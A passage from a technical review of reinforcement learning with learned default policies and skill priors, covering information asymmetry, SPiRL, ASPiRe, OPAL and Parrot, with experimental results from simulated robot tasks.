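| Proprioception and the targets' positions | Walked towards the different targets |

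All three defaults had learned to coordinate the legs, which random actions would hardly ever achieve, but they differed in what else they had learned. A default without the box's position can't steer towards the box, however often the agent has pushed it. A default that receives the box's position but not the targets' can learn that pushing the box is usually worthwhile, but not where to push it. That default was apparently the most useful in this task, since pushing was the part that agents tended to miss.

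The best choice of inputs for the default policy depends on the task. Tirumala and colleagues point out that the box-pushing default would be a poor choice if touching the box reduced the reward, and they found that proprioception alone tended to work best when the agent only had to walk. Galashov and colleagues similarly found that proprioception alone gave the largest gains on most tasks, while adding the box's position helped on a version of the box task.

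The penalty in the ant task was probably modest. The weights tried were 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001. Without discounting, a divergence of 1 at each of the 400 steps would give a total penalty of 40, 4 or 0.4, compared with a reward of 70 for a full success.

### When the agent departs from its default

The divergence at each step also shows when an agent departs from its default. Tirumala and colleagues recorded it for a simulated humanoid that had to follow a moving target. Each time the humanoid had spent ten steps near the target, a new one appeared at a random spot nearby. The default received only proprioception, and on its own it made the humanoid walk forwards in various directions and occasionally turn sharply.

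The divergence jumped each time a new target appeared, because the agent's policy switched to a different movement to turn towards it and the default had no information that would predict the turn. The divergence fell once the humanoid had settled back into a steady gait, and stayed low until the next target. Galashov and colleagues saw the same pattern with their four-legged walker. The divergence was high near each target, where the walker had to stop and turn, and much lower in between.

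This matches the kitchen example, where the first move towards the kettle incurred a large penalty and the next one almost none. The evidence is recordings of individual attempts, but the pattern was the same for two different bodies.

A low divergence doesn't prove that the default is causing the behaviour. The default learned to walk by imitating the policy, so the two would agree on how to walk even if the policy no longer needed guidance. Spikes in the divergence show where the agent's behaviour depends on the information withheld from the default.

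### Hiding everything, and leaving out memory

Galashov and colleagues also tested the extreme case of information asymmetry, in which one default received no input and so was a single fixed list of action probabilities for all situations. They trained an agent on 30 tasks in a 3D environment with 648 possible actions, which combined moving, turning and looking in different directions. The default with no input still clearly outperformed a uniform one. It had learned to move forwards about 70% of the time and backwards about 10%, and it favoured turning right, which may help an agent follow the walls of a maze instead of going in circles.

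This default had mainly learned which actions were worth trying. When the researchers switched to a small, hand-picked set of actions, the gain disappeared. They also found little or no gain for simple bodies or for tasks with frequent rewards. A learned default seems to help most when good behaviour is hard to find by chance.

A default's network, and not only its input, can limit what it learns. Tirumala and colleagues had an agent visit four targets in a pattern where the last two targets determined which one was likely to come next. Only the agent was told the next target. A default without memory learned to go from target to target more or less at random, while one with memory learned the pattern. A new task then used a fixed order that fitted the pattern and was worth 90 in total. On its own, the default with memory earned 82.0 on average and the one without earned 33.9. Hiding the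 next target had little effect on the default with memory, because it could largely infer the target from the previous ones.

### Defaults with two levels

A single bell curve over actions approximates a mixture poorly. Tirumala and colleagues give the example of an agent that must go left (−1) or right (+1) depending on a light that the default policy doesn't observe. The best default would have one peak at −1 and another at +1. A single bell curve has to cover both, so its centre is at 0, which is never the right action.

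Tirumala, Noh and colleagues (2019), in *Exploiting Hierarchy for Learning and Transfer in KL-regularized RL*, address this by splitting both the policy and the default into two levels. The high level picks a code z, and the low level turns the code and its own input into an action. Since different codes can lead to different actions, the default as a whole can have several peaks. Its exact divergence is hard to compute, so they use an upper limit instead:

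KL(a|x) ≤ KL(z|x) + E[ KL(a|z,x) ].

Here KL(z|x) is the divergence between the high levels of the agent and the default, and KL(a|z,x) is the divergence between their low levels given the same code. If the agent and the default share one low-level network, the last term is zero and the agent is penalised only for its choice of code.

In most of these experiments, the goal is hidden from the low level, and the default's high level is very simple. It may be a fixed Gaussian over codes that ignores the state. In that case, anything the default has learned about the situation is in the low level. When Tirumala and colleagues fed random codes to low levels trained on the ant task, the ant behaved much as before. It roamed when the low level received only proprioception, and pushed the box when the low level also received the box's position.

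The two-level default matched the agent much more closely than a single-level default did. In a task where the ant had to push a box to a target, the average divergence was 2.64 for the two-level default and 11.35 for the single-level one. The 2019 and 2020 papers both report these numbers, but one attributes them to a version of the task with three targets and the other to a version with one. Two-level defaults also sped up learning more than single-level defaults on the harder box tasks.

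If the shared low level is frozen, the agent can't learn new movements. Tirumala and colleagues trained an ant to walk and then had it cross a gap of varying width. Walking was enough for small gaps, but wide ones required a jump. Agents with a separate low level could depart from the default, subject to a penalty, and they learned to jump and performed better in the end.

The high level can also be reused with a different body. In the same 2019 paper, the researchers hid the ant's joints from the high level, so its choice of codes couldn't depend on them. They then moved it to a walker with twelve actuators instead of eight and trained only a new low level. This worked better than starting from scratch. The divergence between the high levels provided feedback at every step, which helped because the task's own rewards were sparse.

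### How much to hide

Hiding more than just the goal from a default policy may help when it is reused on new tasks. Salter, Hartikainen and colleagues (2022), in *Priors, Hierarchy, and Information Asymmetry for Skill Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, prove that adding an input can only increase the divergence between the inputs the default received in training and those it receives in the new task, so it is more likely to face unfamiliar situations. They also prove that adding an input lets the default imitate the original policies more accurately, so there is a trade-off in choosing how much to hide.

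They tested this trade-off in two simulated environments. In a maze, the defaults learned from trips through two corridors in any order, and the new tasks required a particular sequence of two or four corridors. In the other environment, a robot arm that had learned to stack two blocks, with the lighter one on top, had to stack four. None of the defaults was told which task it was, but they received different amounts of the history. The table shows average returns over seven seeds and how far the original high-level policy still diverged from each default in the maze after training.

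| Input to the default | Two corridors (maximum 1) | Four corridors (maximum 8) | Four blocks (maximum 4) | Remaining divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No learned default | 0.00 | 2.30 | 0.00 | – |
| Current observation | 0.00 | 2.96 | 2.05 | 0.81 |
| Current and previous step | 0.80 | 6.33 | 3.13 | 0.22 |
| Last 10 steps | 0.25 | 4.12 | 1.25 | 0.12 |
| Last 20 steps | 0.15 | 3.79 | 1.10 | 0.11 |
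| Last 20 steps, filtered | 0.92 | 7.03 | 3.36 | 0.16 |

The default that imitated the original policy best, with 20 steps of history, was far from the best on the new tasks. Including a single previous step in the history made a large difference, perhaps because an agent's position halfway along a corridor doesn't show whether it is going in or out, but its last action does. The length of the history mattered most in the two-corridor task, which gave a reward only at the end.

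To test whether unfamiliar histories were the cause, Salter and colleagues repeated the transfer with a high-level policy already trained on the old tasks. Its early behaviour produced histories closer to those the default policies had been trained on. The default policies with longer histories generally benefited most, as expected under this explanation, though the trend was much weaker in the four-corridor task.

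The paper's own method, in the last row of the table, learns which inputs to hide from the default policy. It gives every input a weight between 0 and 1 and adds a term to the objective that favours concentrating the weight on a few inputs. Many weights ended up near zero, and most of the remaining weight went to the agent's recent actions. The resulting default policy imitated the original policy almost as well as the default given the full 20 steps, and it did best on all three new tasks.

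Salter and colleagues cloned their default policies from recordings of hand-written controllers, with the reward set to zero, and used reward only when training agents on the new tasks. The other defaults in this section were distilled from policies trained on reward. Salter and colleagues argue that the source makes no difference to their analysis, because they assume the old tasks have already been solved. The recordings therefore contained competent behaviour from the start, which isn't true of every offline dataset.

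## Skill priors: how SPiRL learns which skills to try in a given state

SPiRL learns its default policy from recordings of many different tasks. The default receives the whole state, and SPiRL doesn't need to hide the goal from it because the recordings don't label the goals. Like the defaults of Tirumala and colleagues, the same policy has to work for every goal.

A larger set of recordings can slow learning, because it contains more skills and an agent that tries them at random takes longer to find the useful ones. Pertsch and colleagues designed SPiRL to address this problem. It learns both the skills and which of them appear in the recordings in each kind of state.

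### From recordings to skills

The method cuts the recordings into stretches of H consecutive actions and treats each stretch as a skill. When H is 10, a 280-step kitchen recording contains 271 overlapping stretches, most of which start in the middle of a movement. Pertsch and colleagues left skills of flexible length to future work. In *Offline Discovery of Interpretable Skills from Multi-Task Trajectories*, Zhu, Vanniasinghe and colleagues (2026) learn from the data where each skill begins and ends.

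SPiRL trains three networks on these stretches:

1. The encoder q(z|a) reads the H actions, without the states, and outputs a bell curve over codes z. Each code has ten numbers.
2. The decoder takes a code drawn from that bell curve and outputs H actions.
3. The skill prior p(z|s) receives only the state in which the stretch began and outputs its own bell curve over codes.

For each stretch, training minimises the sum

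Σ (aᵢ − âᵢ)² + β · KL( q(z|a) ‖ N(0,I) ) + KL( q̄(z|a) ‖ p(z|s) ).

The squared differences measure how far the decoder's actions âᵢ are from the recorded actions aᵢ. The term with β keeps the codes close to N(0,I), a standard bell curve centred at zero. The weight β is small, at 0.01 for two of the tasks below and 0.0005 for the kitchen.

The last term trains the skill prior to predict the encoder's output from the starting state. The bar over q means that the gradient is stopped there, so this term changes only the prior and not the encoder. Otherwise the encoder could lower the term by giving different movements similar codes, which would be easier to predict but harder to decode. Pertsch and colleagues stop the gradient so that all three networks converge reliably when trained together.

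Neither the encoder nor the decoder receives the state, so a code stands for the same actions everywhere. A code that raises the gripper does so whether or not the gripper is holding a kettle. Everything SPiRL learns about which skill suits which situation is therefore in the prior. In most of Tirumala and colleagues' two-level defaults, that knowledge was in the low level instead.

### Why the prior covers every skill in the data

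Many recorded stretches may start in similar states. The last term, averaged over all stretches that start in state s, is smallest when p(z|s) equals the average of the encoder's outputs for those stretches. So the best prior is a mixture, like the best goal-blind default. In the earlier example, where people reached equally often for the kettle and the microwave, it gives each movement a probability of one half.

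The order of the two distributions in the KL divergence forces the prior p to include both the microwave and the kettle movements. *TMPO* (2026) explains why. With the data's distribution q first, each option contributes q · log(q/p), which goes to infinity as p goes to zero. A prior that left out the microwave would therefore have an enormous loss on every recording of someone reaching for it. With p first, an option with zero probability under p contributes zero, so the prior could ignore the microwave and match the kettle movements closely.

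Pertsch and colleagues train SPiRL's prior with what they call the "reverse" KL divergence, but most current writers would call it "forward". *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), for example, uses "forward" for the divergence that makes a model cover everything in its target, and "reverse" for the one that lets it settle on a single option.

SPiRL's prior is a single bell curve, however, so it can't have two separate peaks. *Importance Weighted Score Matching for Diffusion Samplers with Enhanced Mode Coverage* (2025) works out the result of fitting a single bell curve to data with two peaks. With the covering divergence, the best curve has the overall mean and total variance of the data. With the divergence's arguments in the opposite order, it collapses onto one of the peaks.

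Suppose the codes had only one dimension, with kettle movements centred at −1 and microwave movements at +1, each with a standard deviation of 0.2. The covering prior is centred at 0 with a standard deviation of 1.02. As in the earlier left-or-right example, its most probable choice, 0, belongs to neither movement. The prior covers everything people did, but only about 39% of its draws land within two standard deviations (0.4) of either movement's centre, and many of the rest match neither movement.

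Pertsch and colleagues tried priors that can have several peaks and found that a single bell curve worked equally well in their experiments. A later system, ASPiRe, is based on the premise that a single bell curve doesn't always work as well.

When the agent learns a new task, the penalty on its policy is KL(π ‖ p). The policy is now the first argument, so the penalty averages over the codes the policy uses, and skills it never uses add nothing. In the example, a policy that makes only kettle movements and one that makes only microwave movements each have a divergence of 1.63 from the broad prior. If the prior had collapsed onto the kettle, the microwave policy's divergence would be 50. With the broad prior, the reward therefore determines whether the policy favours kettle or microwave movements.

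### The changed actor-critic loop

To learn a new task, the agent trains a high-level policy π(z|s) that picks codes. The decoder and the prior stay as they are. Pertsch and colleagues adapt the *soft actor-critic* algorithm, which normally rewards the policy for its entropy, by putting the divergence from the prior in place of the entropy bonus. The loop has four steps:

1. The policy picks a code, the decoder turns it into H actions, and the agent carries out all of them. It stores the starting state, the code, the sum of the H rewards and the resulting state.
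2. The critic moves its estimate Q(s,z) towards that sum plus γ · [ Q(s′,z′) − α · KL(π(·|s′) ‖ p(·|s′)) ], where s′ is the resulting state and z′ the policy's next code.
3. The policy moves towards codes with a higher Q, minus α times its divergence from the prior.
4. The penalty weight α adjusts to hold the divergence near the target δ.

The agent makes one decision every H steps instead of one at each step. With H = 10, a reward 280 steps away is 28 decisions away. With SPiRL's discount factor γ of 0.99 per decision, that reward keeps about 75% of its value, compared with about 25% in the earlier kitchen example.

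SPiRL uses a target divergence δ of 1 for a maze task and 5 for two robot tasks. If the policy keeps the prior's spread, a divergence of 1 lets its centre move about 1.4 of the prior's standard deviations along one dimension of the code, and a divergence of 5 lets it move about 3.2.

The agent doesn't observe the state again until it has taken all H actions. If the kettle slips out of the gripper at the third step, the arm completes the other seven anyway. Pertsch and colleagues also tested a decoder that received the state at the start of each skill. It didn't help and sometimes made learning worse, which they attributed to the same code producing different actions in different states. In *Demonstration-Guided Reinforcement Learning with Learned Skills*, Pertsch, Lee and colleagues (2021) later reported that a decoder with access to the state did improve performance. Their decoder received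 the current state at every step, so it could make corrections during a movement.

### Three new tasks

Pertsch and colleagues tested SPiRL on simulated tasks that differed from anything in the recordings:

| Task | Recordings | What was new |
|---|---|---|
| Maze | 85,000 trips by a planner with a map, through small random mazes | A maze four times larger, with a reward only near the goal |
| Block stacking | 37,000 sequences from a noisy hand-written controller with five blocks, stacking up to three times in a row | Eleven blocks, to be stacked as high as possible |
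| Kitchen | 400 sequences by people steering the arm | An unseen order: microwave, kettle, burner, light |

In the maze and stacking tasks, the agent received small camera images. In the kitchen, it received the list of 30 numbers described earlier.

The experiments compared SPiRL with four other agents. One learned from scratch with soft actor-critic. Another started as a behavioural clone of the recordings and then trained with soft actor-critic. The "flat prior" agent had no skills, but was penalised for departing from a learned default over single actions. The fourth chose among SPiRL's skills without the prior. Each agent was trained with three random seeds.

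In the maze, SPiRL learned to reach the goal, and no other agent reached it at any point in training. The experiment used only three seeds, but a difference this large is unlikely to be due to chance.

To see why, the researchers let agents wander through the maze for a million steps without learning. Skills drawn from the skill prior took the agent along hallways and through doorways into large parts of the maze. Skills drawn uniformly often ran it into walls. Single actions drawn from the flat prior didn't produce coherent movement, so the agent explored less of the maze.

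On the two robot tasks, the flat-prior agent did about as well as a policy trained to imitate the recordings, and it failed on the longer sequences. The agent with skills but no prior rarely stacked a block or moved a kitchen object. It did no better than an agent trained from scratch, and sometimes did worse. In sample attempts at the kitchen task, SPiRL completed all four steps, the flat-prior agent completed two, and the agent with skills but no prior completed one.

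SPiRL and the agent without the prior use the same decoder, but only SPiRL has information about which skills suit which state. Without that information, the agent got little use out of its competent movements.

The prior doesn't depend on the new task, so one prior can serve several tasks. Pertsch and colleagues used the same prior to train agents for three different goals in the maze. Crossing doorways helps an agent reach any of these goals, and each agent ended up reaching its own in nearly every attempt.

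### Which parts of the design matter

SPiRL initializes the high-level policy as a copy of the prior's network, then uses the penalty to keep the policy close to the prior. Pertsch and colleagues removed the initialization and the penalty in turn.

When they kept the starting point but replaced the penalty with the ordinary entropy bonus, learning slowed substantially. The policy started with sensible skills but soon lost them, because the bonus rewarded it for spreading its choices over all codes. This shows that a good starting point isn't enough when the policy is rewarded for randomness. It doesn't show how a policy would do if it started from the prior and had neither the penalty nor the bonus.

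When they kept the penalty but started the policy from random weights, the agent still learned the tasks, though more slowly and less stably. Early in training, a policy can keep its divergence low by staying in a small set of states where it already matches the prior, and it then never explores the rest. To prevent this, they had the prior choose all the skills for the first 500,000 steps, then gradually handed the choice to the policy over the next 500,000.

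Pertsch and colleagues also varied the length of the skills and the size of the codes on the stacking task. Very short skills lost the advantage of planning over longer stretches. Very long ones slowed learning because there are many more distinct long movements than short ones. The codes had to be large enough to represent a variety of skills, but increasing their size further made little difference. The researchers attribute this to the prior, which keeps the search within the relevant part of the code space however many dimensions it has.

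### What bad recordings do to a skill prior

A prior that covers all the behaviour in its training data also covers the mistakes. Pertsch and colleagues tested this by mixing random behaviour into the stacking data. The SPiRL agent stacked an average of 3.5 blocks with no random data, 2.0 with 50% and 1.0 with 75%. The best of the other agents stacked 1.5 using only good data, so SPiRL still did better than it with 50% random data but worse with 75%.

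The penalty probably explains little of this decline. If half the skills in a state are random movements, an ideal prior gives them half its probability, and a policy that avoids them adds only ln 2, or 0.69, to its divergence. The effect on the search is much larger. If a task needs ten useful skills in a row, an agent that draws a useful one half the time gets all ten about once in 1,000 attempts. An agent that draws one a quarter of the time gets all ten about once in a million attempts.

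Mediocre recordings do less harm than random ones. In the maze, Pertsch and colleagues replaced the planner's trips with those of a behavioural clone that hit a wall 2.5 times per trip on average. With the resulting prior, the agent explored less widely but still learned to reach a distant goal in every attempt in less than a million steps. Without the prior, it hadn't reached the goal after three million.

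In *Self-Improving Skill Learning for Robust Skill-based Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, Lee, Bae and colleagues (2025) retrained SPiRL on recordings of expert controllers whose actions they had disturbed with increasing amounts of noise. They report the average return over five seeds, with a reward of 1 for each completed subtask in the kitchen and office and 1 for reaching the goal in the mazes.

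| Task | No added noise | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kitchen | 3.11 | 3.37 | 2.06 | 0.83 |
| Office | 0.65 | 0.91 | 0.49 | 0.42 |
| Point in a maze | 0.77 | 0.89 | 0.80 | 0.81 |
| Ant in a maze | 0.64 | 0.76 | 0.50 | 0.30 |

A little noise raised average performance on all four tasks, although in the kitchen and office the gain was within the variation between runs. Lee and colleagues suggest that the noise made the recordings more varied. More noise greatly reduced performance in the kitchen, where skills learned from the noisiest data couldn't get the gripper onto the microwave's handle. Performance in the maze hardly dropped. The agent there is a point with no joints to coordinate and nothing to grasp, so it can probably tolerate less precise skills.

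### Weighting the recordings by quality

Anakewat, Osa and Harada (2026), in *Learning Hierarchical Skill Policies with Offline Quality-Diversity Reinforcement Learning*, trace the problem to the training objective. An encoder and decoder like SPiRL's minimise the reconstruction error over all stretches, so they learn to reproduce a failed grasp as faithfully as a successful one. The networks use part of their capacity to model noise, and the codes for useful skills are mixed with codes for useless ones.

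Their remedy, QDOS, needs recordings that include rewards. It uses them to estimate the *advantage* A of each stretch, which is how much more return the stretch leads to than expected from its starting state. It then weights each stretch in training in proportion to exp(A/λ). With λ at 0.5, a stretch whose advantage is higher by 1 counts 7.4 times as much.

The same exponential, with λ in place of α, turns a default policy into the best penalised policy. QDOS therefore applies part of reward's influence while the agent is still learning its skills, before it meets the new task.

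Advantage weighting alone could leave only a few skills, so QDOS adds a diversity term. The method draws a random code, runs the decoder on it, and checks whether the encoder can recover the code from the resulting behaviour. The encoder can do this only if different codes produce noticeably different behaviour. QDOS also weights this term by advantage, so that it doesn't encourage a variety of unsuccessful behaviours.

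Anakewat and colleagues compared QDOS with SUPE, an earlier method that reuses offline data in the same way but treats all stretches of it equally. The clearest gain was on a task where a simulated ant pushes a football to a goal. QDOS scored 80 out of 100 there, compared with SUPE's 27. On the "mixed" kitchen data, QDOS scored 100 and SUPE scored 85. These scores are averages over three seeds, some with a large spread, and use the better of two settings for the diversity term on each task. With the setting that was best for football, QDOS scored 83 on the mixed kitchen data, slightly below SUPE. It also had no advantage on clean recordings of a robot moving cubes.

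QDOS trains its high-level policy with an entropy bonus and no penalty for leaving the learned prior, so its results concern the quality of the skills. The same weighting has yet to be tested as a way to improve SPiRL's prior, which also determines the states in which those skills are tried.

Lee and colleagues propose another remedy. They let a second policy explore near the recorded behaviour on a set of training tasks, then retrain the encoder, decoder and prior on its most successful attempts. They also give more weight to recordings with a high predicted return. At the highest noise level in the kitchen, this raised the average return from SPiRL's 0.83 to 3.48. Much of that improvement comes from extra practice on rewarded tasks, which SPiRL didn't have.

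The method in *Skill-Enhanced Reinforcement Learning Acceleration from Heterogeneous Demonstrations* (Zhang and Guo, 2024) needs no rewards in the recordings, only a small set known to come from experts. Zhang and Guo add ten times as many recordings of a barely trained agent and treat these as unlabelled instead of bad, since some contain useful fragments. A separate network learns to tell expert skills from the rest, while the encoder learns to make that difficult, so what the method learns from the experts spreads to similar skills in the unlabelled recordings. The method learned faster than SPiRL in all four environments tested, with five seeds each.

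### Skills that are competent but irrelevant

Even if the recordings are perfect, a prior learned from many tasks leads the agent to try every skill that makes sense in a state, including many that are irrelevant to its current task.

SkiLD (Pertsch and colleagues, 2021) narrows the choice of skills using a few demonstrations of the new task: 5 for a maze, 20 for the kitchen and 50 for an office-cleaning robot. It uses these to learn a second, task-specific default, which is reliable only in states like those in the demonstrations. Another network estimates how closely the current state resembles those states, as a number D(s) between 0 and 1. SkiLD multiplies the penalty for departing from the task-specific default by D(s), and the penalty for departing from the general prior by 1 − D(s), so the agent falls back on the general prior in unfamiliar states. SkiLD learned all three tasks faster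 than SPiRL, which received no demonstrations of them.

### ASPiRe: several priors, weighted by situation

In *ASPiRe*, Xu, Veloso and Song (2022) argue that a single prior for a varied dataset tends to learn an "average" behaviour, as in the example where the most probable code matched neither the kettle nor the microwave. ASPiRe instead starts from separate datasets, each with expert recordings of one skill, such as navigating a maze or avoiding an obstacle. All the skills share one encoder and decoder, but each has its own prior pᵢ(z|s).

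On a new task, the penalty is a weighted sum over these priors,

α · Σᵢ wᵢ(s) · KL( π(·|s) ‖ pᵢ(·|s) ),

with weights that depend on the state and add up to 1. Writing out the logarithms shows that this is equivalent to a penalty for leaving a single combined default, proportional to

p₁(z|s)^w₁ · p₂(z|s)^w₂ · …,

plus an amount that the policy can't change. Because the priors multiply, the combined default gives a high probability only to skills that every heavily weighted prior allows.

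Suppose an obstacle is straight ahead and the goal is beyond it, slightly to the left. The probabilities below are invented, and both priors have a weight of one half.

| Skill | Navigation prior | Avoidance prior | Average of the two | Combined default |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go forward | 80% | 2% | 41% | 23% |
| Go left | 15% | 49% | 32% | 49% |
| Go right | 5% | 49% | 27% | 28% |

A single prior trained on the pooled data would learn the average, which still favours driving into the obstacle. The combined default favours going round the obstacle on the side nearer the goal, although neither prior clearly favours that route over every other option.

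ASPiRe learns the weights during the new task. In each state, it looks for weights whose combined default produces skills with the highest average Q, estimated from 20 samples. Early estimates of Q are unreliable, so an extra term keeps the weights nearly equal at first and then fades.

ASPiRe also differs from SPiRL in that its critic estimates future rewards without subtracting future penalties, so the agent isn't discouraged from entering states where it will have to depart from the priors.

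Xu and colleagues tested ASPiRe with eight seeds on three tasks with sparse rewards. A point had to cross a maze with obstacles, an ant had to push a box past an obstacle, and an ant had to do the same inside a maze. On all three tasks, ASPiRe learned faster and reached higher success rates than SPiRL, which used a single prior trained on the pooled data. Learning from scratch and fine-tuning a behaviour-cloned policy both failed.

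The learned weights varied with the situation. In the point maze, the avoidance prior had a substantial weight when an obstacle was in view, and the navigation prior dominated when there was none. In a version of the ant maze that didn't involve the box, the pushing prior received a low weight. Fixed equal weights did well when all the priors were relevant, but much worse than learned weights on this version. Adapting the weights therefore helps largely because it can switch off a prior that isn't useful.

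Xu and colleagues also let the combined default control the agent directly, and it performed poorly because its range of skills was too broad to solve a particular task. For the same reason, the agent did much worse in the point maze when a target divergence of 6 kept it too close to the default. It learned well with a target of 12 or 18, but had too little guidance at 32. These targets are larger than SPiRL's partly because ASPiRe's weighted sum can't fall to zero when the priors disagree, even if the policy matches the combined default exactly.

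The comparison with SPiRL isn't entirely even, since ASPiRe is given recordings already grouped by skill. Someone has to sort the recordings or collect them separately for each skill, and Xu and colleagues acknowledge that the boundaries between skills can be ambiguous. They leave finding such groups in unlabelled recordings to future work.

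## OPAL and frozen generative policies: building the default into the action space

A KL penalty discourages unusual behaviour, but a large enough reward can outweigh it. The other way to impose a default policy is to build it into the action space. The agent picks codes, and a decoder trained on recorded behaviour turns them into movements. Unrecorded behaviour may have a code that is very hard to find, or no code at all. SPiRL uses both a decoder and a penalty, while OPAL and several newer methods rely mainly on the decoder.

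### How OPAL learns its primitives

Ajay and colleagues call their skills *primitives*. They cut the recordings into stretches τ of ten steps and train three networks on them:

1. The encoder q(z|τ) reads the ten states as well as the ten actions, and outputs a bell curve over codes of eight numbers.
2. The decoder π(a|s,z) receives the code and the current state at every step, and outputs a bell curve over actions.
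3. The prior ρ(z|s₀) receives only the first state of the stretch and outputs a bell curve over codes.

Training minimises the average of

−Σ log π(aₜ|sₜ,z), subject to KL( q(z|τ) ‖ ρ(z|s₀) ) ≤ ε on average.

The first part trains the decoder to reproduce the recorded actions. In practice, the researchers replace the constraint with a penalty, adding the divergence to the loss with a weight of 0.1.

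Unlike SPiRL's decoder, OPAL's receives the state, so one code can produce different joint movements in different states, and the decoder can react if the kettle slips halfway through a primitive. Much of what OPAL learns about how to act in each state is in the decoder. An agent can ignore a prior by choosing an unlikely code, but the decoder still determines which actions that code produces.

The KL constraint also shapes the encoder, an effect that SPiRL blocks. The constraint favours codes that are predictable from the first state, which discourages the encoder from memorising the details of each stretch. Too strong a constraint would be harmful. Ajay and colleagues point out that if a single policy had produced all the recordings, the decoder could imitate it perfectly without using the code. Every code would then lead to the same behaviour, leaving the agent nothing to choose between.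 With a weak constraint, the encoder can lower the loss by giving different stretches different codes.

### Learning a task without acting

OPAL's main use is *offline reinforcement learning*, where the agent learns a task from a fixed dataset with rewards and takes no actions during training. The main danger is overestimating the value of actions that aren't in the dataset. An offline agent can't correct the error by trying the action, so the error persists and the policy comes to favour the action. To counter this, *conservative Q-learning* (CQL) lowers the estimated values of actions that the policy favours, relative to those of recorded actions.

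OPAL applies CQL to codes instead of actions. The encoder assigns a code z to each ten-step stretch, which turns the stretch into a single transition:

(s₀, z, r₀ + γr₁ + … + γ⁹r₉, s₁₀).

CQL learns a high-level policy π(z|s) from these transitions as if z were an ordinary action. SUPE relabels recordings similarly for agents that also explore. Behavioural cloning trains the decoder further to keep its movements consistent with the assigned codes, but the reward never changes it. The prior has no direct role at this stage. The agent stays near the recorded behaviour because the decoder produces such behaviour, and because CQL gives low values to codes that the encoder didn't assign in similar states.

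### How common the best policy has to be

Ajay and colleagues prove a limit on how much return an agent can lose by acting only through primitives. Let SubOpt be the difference in return between the task's optimal policy and the best policy an agent could build from the primitives. With high probability,

SubOpt ≤ [ 2ξ · R_max / ((1 − γᶜ)(1 − γ)) ] · ( ζ + √(e/2) ),

where c is the number of steps in a primitive and R_max is the largest possible reward for one step. The other symbols describe the data and the training:

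- ζ measures how uncommon the optimal policy is in the data. It is the average distance, over c steps, between the optimal policy and the policies that produced the recordings, on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap).
- e measures how much worse the decoder predicts the recorded actions than a perfect model of those policies would, plus an allowance for the limited amount of data.
- ξ is the largest factor by which the optimal policy visits a state more often than recorded stretches begin there.

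The loss is small if the recordings resemble optimal behaviour, start in the states that matter and decode accurately. Longer primitives reduce the factor 1/(1 − γᶜ). With γ at 0.99, it is 100 for one-step primitives and about 10.5 for ten-step ones. But longer primitives are also harder to decode, which raises e.

The bound is useful only when ζ is very small. With γ at 0.99 and ten-step primitives, it is below the largest possible loss only if ζ + √(e/2) is less than 0.096, even with ξ at its minimum of 1. If the optimal policy produced a fraction p of the recordings and the rest had nothing in common with it, ζ would be 1 − p, so more than 90% of the recordings would have to come from the optimal policy.

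This strictness comes from a step in the proof that replaces the best possible agent with one that draws codes at the frequencies found in the data. A real agent can learn from the reward to pick useful primitives, even if only one in ten is useful. OPAL can therefore work on data for which the bound gives no guarantee, and the experiments suggest that it does.

### Ant mazes and kitchens

Two of the offline tasks use a simulated ant that has to walk from one corner of a maze to the opposite one, with a reward only on arrival. The recordings show ants moving around the maze without that goal. The other two tasks use the kitchen datasets. Ajay and colleagues report these success rates, in per cent:

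| Task | Behavioural cloning | CQL | CQL with OPAL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant, medium maze | 0 | 53.7 | 81.1 |
| Ant, large maze | 0 | 14.9 | 70.3 |
| Kitchen, "mixed" data | 47.5 | 52.4 | 69.3 |
| Kitchen, "partial" data | 33.8 | 50.1 | 80.2 |

The figures are averages over four seeds. Another offline method, EMAQ, matched OPAL on the mixed kitchen data with 70.8%, but never reached the goal in either maze.

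CQL with and without OPAL learned from the same recorded data, and neither agent took an action before its final test, so better exploration can't explain these gains. Ajay and colleagues contrast this with earlier work on agents that learn skills by acting, which found that the skills helped mainly by improving exploration.

They considered two other explanations. Codes might be better actions to choose from than joint commands, or the longer steps might make values easier to learn. To separate the two, they trained OPAL with one-step primitives. Its success rate in the medium maze was 55.3%, close to the 53.7% of CQL alone. They conclude that the longer steps are one of the main reasons for the gain. Offline algorithms estimate each value partly from the value at the next decision, so errors build up from one decision to the next, and ten-step primitives leave a tenth as many decisions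 between the ant and the goal.

Shortening the primitives from ten steps to one increases the number of decisions and also removes the constraint on whole sequences of actions. Ten actions chosen separately can each resemble the data and still make the ant twitch on the spot. The comparison therefore doesn't show how much of the gain from ten-step primitives comes from fewer decisions and how much from more coherent movements.

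Long steps alone don't make a good action space. In early experiments on the medium maze, Ajay and colleagues grouped the recordings into ten clusters and trained one skill on each. When they clustered by how the ant's position changed from step to step, CQL's success rate rose to 59.1%. When they treated the positions as unrelated to each other, the clusters mostly reflected where in the maze the ant was, and success fell to 15.1%, much worse than with the original joint commands.

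OPAL's primitives also helped without any reward. Given ten demonstrations of the task, an agent that cloned the sequence of codes reached the goal in 81.5% of attempts in the medium maze. An agent that cloned the actions directly succeeded in 30.1%, even though it had first trained on the same undirected recordings. In the large maze, the rates were 63.5% and 9.2%.

### The same primitives with exploration

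Ajay and colleagues also let agents learn by acting in the mazes. Here the decoder stayed fixed, and the agent received a KL penalty for choosing codes that were unlikely under the prior. The agent succeeded 81.6% of the time in the medium maze with the sparse reward, but it never reached the goal in the large maze, even after 17.5 million steps.

The decoder could produce the right movements for the large maze, but the exploring agent didn't find the right sequence of them with the sparse reward. When the reward was instead based on the ant's distance from the goal, an agent succeeded in 81.5% of attempts there. The offline agent had also reached the goal with the sparse reward, since its data already covered the routes.

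A decoder that reads the state can also hurt performance when the new task looks different from the recordings. Ajay and colleagues learned five-step primitives from recordings of a single pick-and-place task for use on ten robot-arm tasks. They removed the state from the decoder's input, as in SPiRL. The average success rate across the ten tasks rose from 15.2% to 70.1% with the same learning algorithm.

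### Parrot keeps every action possible

OPAL gives no guarantee that every useful action has a code. Singh and colleagues designed Parrot to provide one. Its decoder, a *normalizing flow*, computes an action a = f(z;s) from a code with as many numbers as the action, through a series of reversible steps. A typical step splits the numbers into two groups, u and v. It leaves u unchanged and replaces v with

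v · exp(k(u,s)) + t(u,s),

where networks compute k and t from u and the camera image. To reverse the step, one computes k and t from the unchanged u and solves for v. The next step can treat the groups the other way round. Parrot uses four such steps.

Reversibility also makes it possible to calculate the exact probability density of a recorded action:

p(a|s) = p(f⁻¹(a;s)) · |det ∂f⁻¹(a;s)/∂a|.

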